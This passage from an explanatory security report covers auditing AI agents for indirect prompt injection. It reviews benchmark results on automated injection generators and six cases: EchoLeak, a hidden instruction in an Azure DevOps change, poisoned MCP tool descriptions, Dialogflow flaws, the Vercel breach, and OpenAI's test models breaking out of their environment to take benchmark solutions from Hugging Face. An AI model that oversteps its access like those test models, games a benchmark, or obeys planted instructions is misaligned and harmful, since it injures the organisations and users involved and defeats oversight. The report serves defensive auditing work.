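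To find out why one setup fails and another doesn't, testers have to change one thing at a time. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) draws on a 14-model study to propose a method that does this and also adapts its attacks. System cards rarely allow such a comparison, because a new model often comes with new safeguards and new tests. System cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model than Opus 5, appeared less than two months after the July results.

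Some figures that look like attack results come from other kinds of assessment. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) claims in its full headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The assessment behind it, the AI Risk Quadrant, scored 100 agents on how attackers could reach them, how much damage the agents could do and what controls they had. The 11% are the agents that combined a large attack surface with strong defences. An auditor could use those scores to decide which agents to examine first, but they don't show how many agents followed a hostile document's instructions.

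### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

Developers often collect successful attacks and train a model to resist them. In November, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection produces a safer model, using two programs that learn to write injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

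He and colleagues then trained copies of the model on each collection and attacked them in three unfamiliar ways. They did the same with a second model, Llama-8B. The table shows each copy's worst result of the three, out of 40 AgentDojo tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model practises and receives a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, whereas in supervised training it copies recorded correct actions.

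| Model and training | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but this is limited evidence. Three of the differences are only one or two tasks. The fourth, 11 tasks against 19, falls just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance, if the tasks count as independent. For Llama-8B, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671), so those rows are a poor test of whether a larger collection helps. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already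 broken them on the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates are higher than a random selection would give.

The contents of the collections provide better evidence. He et al. had a model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into a list of strategies. They then graded, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. The score would have kept rising if the programs had kept finding new strategies. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine intervals. Both programs had incentives to vary their attacks, but these were based on differences in wording, so a program could satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick.

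The study supports the claim that a few strategies recur in thousands of wordings. This is weaker than the headline of Zorz's article, which suggests that a team may be finding "the same prompt injection thousands of times". The evidence is also limited because a model assigned the grades and all the unfamiliar attacks belonged to one family.

When He and colleagues rewarded their own program, PIPETTE, for new strategies and also changed the training method, PIPETTE scored about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B. Attackers then rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts per task and succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. This is an advance on the defences that failed in 2025, although a true success rate of 7% could still produce no successes in 40 tasks.

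The ordinary training methods also reduced performance on normal tasks. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed 15.46% of these tasks, down from 40.21%. Part of its resistance to attacks may therefore have come from completing fewer tasks of any kind.

An auditor at the shop should count strategies as well as tickets. If 300 tickets all claim that a manager has already approved the refund and none succeeds, the auditor has learned a lot about that claim but very little about whether a false delivery record would work. The report should give the number of attempts and successes for each strategy, because the overall success rate depends on how many tickets of each kind the auditor happened to write.

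### Whether falling rates justify wider permissions

Suppose the shop wants to raise its refund cap from £100 to £250 because it has switched to a better model. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between two versions of Claude Opus. If those rates applied to the shop and each successful attacker got one refund, the expected loss per attacker would go from

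$$0.055 \times £100 = £5.50 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.020 \times £250 = £5.00$$

The better model would roughly offset the added risk of the higher cap. This is a reasonable business argument because the shop can afford the worst single loss and its daily limit restricts total losses. The argument assumes that the benchmark resembles the shop's tickets and that the larger payout won't attract more attackers. The shop can monitor both in its own records.

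The same reasoning fails for a login that can read all 40,000 accounts. At a 2.0% success rate, the expected loss is 800 customers' details for each attacker who makes 15 attempts and copies everything. The new model is better than the old one, whose rate gives 2,200, but no shop should accept either loss. An expected loss of one account would require a rate of 0.0025%, and the auditor would need about 120,000 independent attempts with no successes to demonstrate it.

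Others give such rates no weight. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, whom Willison (2025) quotes, wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have become much harder to fool since then, but Schneier's standard is security against an adversary who chooses the attack, and a low average doesn't meet it. On this view, an organisation should rely only on limits outside the model when it grants permissions.

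That rule is right for losses the shop can't bear, but it goes too far as a general one. External limits still let the assistant do some things, such as refund £80 on a customer's own order or write a summary that an employee will believe. Within those limits, a model that attackers fool less often saves the shop money. The limits can also contain mistakes, as ScopeGate's did when it accepted a value that wasn't a number, and a resistant model makes an attacker less likely to reach the faulty code.

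The table sets out which decisions each kind of evidence can support.

| Evidence | What it can help decide | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Rates for several models under the same attacks | Which model to use | The amount the assistant may refund |
| Successes within a fixed number of adaptive attempts | How urgent a repair is, and what losses to expect under a cap | Removing the cap |
| A script's forbidden calls, together with the code that refuses them | Whether to connect a tool | A claim that customers can't deceive the assistant within the rules |
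| The largest loss the credentials allow | The size of the cap, and which tools to leave out | A forecast of how often losses will occur |

One successful attack is enough to justify some decisions. If one ticket out of 1,000 gets the test copy to email a neighbour's account to an outside address, the shop should switch off the email tool that day, without waiting for enough trials to estimate how often the attack works.

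## Reported failures and whether an audit would have found them

The shop's assistant is an invented example, so this section uses six published cases from 2025 and 2026 as a rough test of whether the same audit steps would find faults in real products. Four are demonstrations by security researchers, with no known victims. The other two are real intrusions, one of which began inside an AI company's own tests, without an outside attacker.

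### Outsiders who used a reader's access

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail and documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee a single email. When Copilot retrieved the email to answer a question, it could follow the instructions inside and send internal data to the outsider. The outsider needed no login, and the employee didn't have to click anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that any data in the model's input could leak this way.

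In the EchoLeak attack, the sender supplied the input, and Copilot used the employee's access. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injections and a filter to remove links, but the attack got past both. Copilot had no firm rule like the one in FIDES, which lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. In that attack, the model writes private data into the address of a link.

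The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers didn't have to do anything to get the fix and that there is no evidence of malicious use. Customers could be at risk without making a mistake, because the cause was Copilot's default configuration, according to the title of Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

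An auditor who listed everyone able to write to Copilot's input would have started with anyone who knows an employee's email address. The auditor would then have looked for a control on that path and found the classifier and the link filter. The classifier fails the audit's test because an attacker may fool it. The link filter might have passed, but a customer's auditor couldn't read its code. The audit would therefore have reported an open path to private data without finding the specific flaw. A company could still have used that finding to decide which documents Copilot should be able to search.

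The Azure DevOps case is closer to the shop's. Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where programmers store code and review one another's proposed changes. The firm Manifold Security published its demonstration on 21 July 2026, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026). Someone with access to one project proposed a change and hid an instruction in a part of its description that the website doesn't display. According to *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), a developer then asked an AI assistant to review the change. The assistant, connected through Microsoft's own MCP server, used the developer's permissions to open a project that was closed to the attacker. It then copied confidential pages into the discussion of the change, where the attacker could read them.

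Every credential in this case was valid and belonged to the person who started the assistant. The same thing happens at the shop when an employee asks for a summary under her own token and the assistant uses her permissions to follow instructions in the customer's ticket. The missing control was a limit on what the assistant could open during a review.

Microsoft had a safeguard called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model tell it from instructions. Its developers had added spotlighting to the tools that return wiki pages and build pipelines but not to the one that returns descriptions of changes. NCC Group warns about forgotten checks like this one. But the researchers noted that using spotlighting everywhere would only have made the attack harder. Microsoft acknowledged the report and assessed how urgent the problem was, but Underhill gives no date for a fix.

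Of the six cases, this is the one a customer's audit would most clearly have caught. The auditor could have used the credentials the assistant holds during a review to try to open a page in another project. If the page opened, the auditor would have had a finding, whether or not anyone knew about spotlighting. The customer could also have fixed the problem without waiting for Microsoft, by giving the assistant a separate account that can open only the project under review.

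### Faults that arrive with other people's software

In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* reported two experiments with Cursor, a programming assistant. The researchers connected it to a tool of their own that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description, which the model receives in full, also contained an instruction to read private files and pass their contents as an extra argument. Cursor did both, and although it asked the user to confirm the call, its confirmation window hid the argument that contained the files.

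In the second experiment, the attack didn't require the assistant to call the malicious tool. The tool's description contained an instruction about a trusted email tool on a different server, and Cursor sent the user's emails to an address the researchers had chosen instead of to the recipient the user had named.

In these attacks, the tool's supplier wrote the input. The first used the developer's access to files, and the second used the right to send mail through somebody else's tool. Nobody had reviewed the descriptions, and the user couldn't see what the call would send. Invariant Labs recommended showing descriptions to users. It also recommended pinning each tool by comparing a hash of its description with that of the approved version before use, because a supplier can change a description after approval.

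Invariant Labs sells security products for agents, so it had a commercial interest in issuing the warning, but both experiments show the behaviour directly. In its notice, it named Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor among the companies with susceptible products and recorded no response from any of them. The problem was still current in July 2026, when Microsoft warned customers about hidden instructions in tool descriptions. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* includes advice to keep a list of approved servers and review changes to them.

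The audit's inventory step would have exposed the malicious description if somebody had read the saved copy. The case also shows that the audit of the shop missed an outside writer. It lists customers and the courier but not the company that runs the parcel-tracking server, whose tool description is part of the model's input. Fixing the recipient of every email wouldn't stop this company from obtaining customers' details, because the model could send them in the arguments to the company's own tool. The shop's code should therefore send the tracking server only a parcel number.

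Google's Dialogflow CX is a service for building customer-service chatbots, and Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports that companies also use it for financial services and health care. The service had a fault that no description would have revealed. Developers can add short programs, called code blocks, to a chatbot. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that Google ran all the code blocks in a customer's project in one shared environment, where code from one chatbot could replace the software that ran the code blocks for every chatbot in the project. A person with permission to edit a single chatbot could therefore read the other chatbots' conversations and make those chatbots ask users for passwords.

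Exploiting the flaw did not require fooling a model, as The Hacker News (2026) notes in contrasting it with several recent attacks that did. The input came from an editor, or from someone who had stolen an editor's login, and it ran with the authority of the shared environment. The missing control was separation between chatbots, which Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism would have suggested.

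Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first security update in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Varonis knew of no attacks before then, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because an intruder could restore the chatbot's original settings and the customer's logs didn't record the replaced software.

A customer's auditor could have found that the permission allowed its holder to run code. The permission's name suggests that it covers editing a conversation plan, but the plan can contain code, so the permission table should have listed "run any program" among the rights held. Varonis says that customers had no direct visibility into the shared environment or control over it, but the invented-phrase test might have revealed the sharing from outside. With Google's permission, the auditor could have stored a phrase from one chatbot's code and looked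 for it from another's.

The security company Tenable described a different Dialogflow flaw in 2025. Some of the service's tools ran under a Google service identity with broad rights, and anyone who could edit a tool could use that identity to start cloud programs they had no permission to run. The problem is the same as with the shop's shared service account, except that the customer didn't create this identity.

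### A permission granted by one employee

On 19 April 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, disclosed an intrusion that it traced to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used (Vercel, 2026). According to Trend Micro, malware had infected Context.ai in about February, and attackers used its OAuth tokens for Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for organisations. They took over the employee's Google account, then reached Vercel's internal systems and obtained environment variables from some customers' projects. These are settings a program loads when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys.

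The attackers acted with a Vercel employee's authority, using access the employee had given to a Context.ai product. They did not write anything for a model to read. Vercel did not effectively limit what the product could open, so the theft at Context.ai allowed the attackers to steal from Vercel as well.

Vercel published the identifier of the compromised application so that other organisations could check whether their employees had also connected it. VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* says Vercel found no evidence of access to the variables it classes as sensitive, or of tampering with the software packages it publishes. This does not rule out exposed passwords, because a customer may have stored one without marking it as sensitive.

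Whether an audit would have found the weakness depends on the audit's scope. An audit of Vercel's own AI products would have had no reason to examine a tool that one employee had connected to a work account. An audit that worked backwards from credentials would have found it if the scope had included staff accounts, since an administrator can list the outside applications that have access to them. An audit of the shop could miss the same kind of connection. An employee who connects an AI note-taker to her work mailbox gives it access to customers' letters, but the note-taker appears nowhere in the support assistant's code.

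An audit of Vercel could have reduced the access the stolen tokens gave, or led Vercel to block the connection, but it could not have detected the malware at Context.ai.

### The breach that began in a test

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for AI developers. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability.

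The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't released. For the test, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left out the safeguards it uses in public products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, gained further rights in OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, broke in, and took solutions from its production database.

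Hugging Face's account is consistent with this one. The intruders entered through a dataset that made the company's processing software run their code, collected credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company logged more than 17,000 events and found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets. OpenAI also found that during the incident its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

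In a preliminary account, OpenAI says the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. This is the company's interpretation of its own models, and it had asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour independently. Even if that interpretation is wrong, there was no outside attacker, because OpenAI traced the activity to its own evaluation.

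This was privilege escalation under the audit's definition, no matter who is considered the cause. The staff who wrote the test had no right to enter Hugging Face's database, so they could not delegate that right to the models. From Hugging Face's side, the case is more conventional because the intruders came from outside and used stolen credentials and software flaws.

The breach contradicts the assumption that agents escalate only when an adversary's input prompts them. But OpenAI had instructed these models to pursue advanced exploitation and had removed much of what normally restrains them, so the case is poor evidence about a support assistant that answers tickets. The tests in which agents exceeded ordinary instructions in about a fifth of runs are more relevant to the shop, even though their consequences were much smaller.

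The audit traces paths from people who can write text that the model reads, so it has no row for an action that nobody's text called for. To cover such actions, the auditor can add the model itself to the list of writers, with only the rights that the task requires. The rest of the procedure stays the same, because the search for a control already assumes the worst possible output, whoever or whatever caused it.

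It is harder to establish what rights an agent holds. An auditor reads these from credentials and connections, which would have shown that OpenAI's test environment could reach only a server for installing software. The models used that connection to gain much wider access. When an agent can run code and find unknown flaws, the permission table shows the least it can do, and it may be able to do more. This matters less for the shop's assistant, which can only submit structured requests to fixed functions.

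An auditor wouldn't have found the unknown flaw by reading settings, but could have assumed that the software server had failed and tested what else stood between the models and the internet. OpenAI's account suggests that other obstacles remained but that the models could overcome them. At Hugging Face, the list of writers would have included anyone able to upload a dataset, and the auditor would next have needed to find out which credentials the processing software could reach.

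OpenAI imposed stricter infrastructure controls, accepting slower research, and deactivated the unreleased model. It also reported the flaw in the software server to the server's maker. Hugging Face closed the routes through its dataset software, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face had another problem that an audit could reveal in advance. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to an open model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An organisation that plans to use a model to investigate incidents can test beforehand whether the model will analyse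 such logs.

### The cases and their missing controls

| Case | Source of the input | Authority used | Missing control | Audit step most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, demonstration | Sender of an email | The employee's | A firm limit on where data may go | Listing writers, then looking for a control |
| Azure DevOps, demonstration | Author of a proposed change | The reviewer's | Access limited to the project under review | Trying a forbidden call with the assistant's credentials |
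| Malicious tool description, demonstration | Supplier of the tool | The user's file access and email tool | Review and pinning of descriptions; a complete approval request | Saving and reading descriptions for the inventory |
| Dialogflow CX, demonstration | Editor of one chatbot | The shared environment's | Separation between chatbots | The permission table, but only for the right to run code |
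| Vercel and Context.ai, intrusion | None; attackers used tokens | The employee's | Limits on outside applications | The inventory, if the scope includes staff accounts |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, intrusion | OpenAI's models | Stolen credentials and rights gained through flaws | A sufficient second barrier at OpenAI; isolation of uploaded datasets at Hugging Face | Testing what remains after the first barrier fails |

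Three of the six cases (Dialogflow, Vercel and the OpenAI breach) did not involve feeding a model misleading text. An audit that tested only for prompt injection would have missed all three.

### Hindsight, selection and closed products

Matching a fault to an audit step is easy once somebody has described it. Before July 2026, the hidden part of a description in Azure DevOps would have been one entry in a long list of texts that a programming assistant reads. Even the shop's small system had 16 combinations of writer, task and tool, all of them bad. A large company could have thousands, and its auditors would have to choose which to test first.

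"Expose" in the table also covers findings of very different value. An auditor could write "excessive permissions" about nearly any organisation and later take credit for predicting a breach. The prediction is useful only if the report named the path, such as a reviewer's assistant that can open other projects. The table can't replace a fair trial of the method, which would give auditors copies of these systems from before the disclosures, mixed with systems that have no known fault, and count both hits and false alarms.

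The selection of cases is also biased. Security companies found all four of the demonstrated flaws, and they have reasons to publish what is new and alarming. A policy check that refuses a forbidden refund is rarely reported, so it is unsurprising that every case in the table lacks a control. The table does not show how often such controls fail when organisations do have them. The proportion of demonstrations to intrusions does not show how common real attacks are either, because victims may not notice an attack or may choose not to disclose it.

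Flaws inside a vendor's product limit what even a skilled auditor can find. Another Dialogflow flaw let people who could edit a chatbot's outgoing connections gain rights over a whole project. Google repaired it on its own servers in February 2025, and customers didn't have to act. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is dated December 2025. A customer who relied on such databases would have learned of the flaw about ten months after the repair.

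The auditor can ask a vendor how it separates one customer's agents from another's, who has tested that separation, and how soon it tells customers about flaws. Without independent test results, the answers are only claims, and the report should mark the component "not inspected", because "no findings" would suggest that someone had inspected it.

A customer can still limit the loss from a component it can't inspect. The main Dialogflow flaw reached every chatbot with code blocks in the same project, but Varonis doesn't describe it crossing into other projects. A bank with ten such chatbots in one project risked exposing the conversations of all ten. The bank could have kept its payments chatbot's conversations away from the editors of the other nine by giving that chatbot its own project, even without knowing about the flaw.
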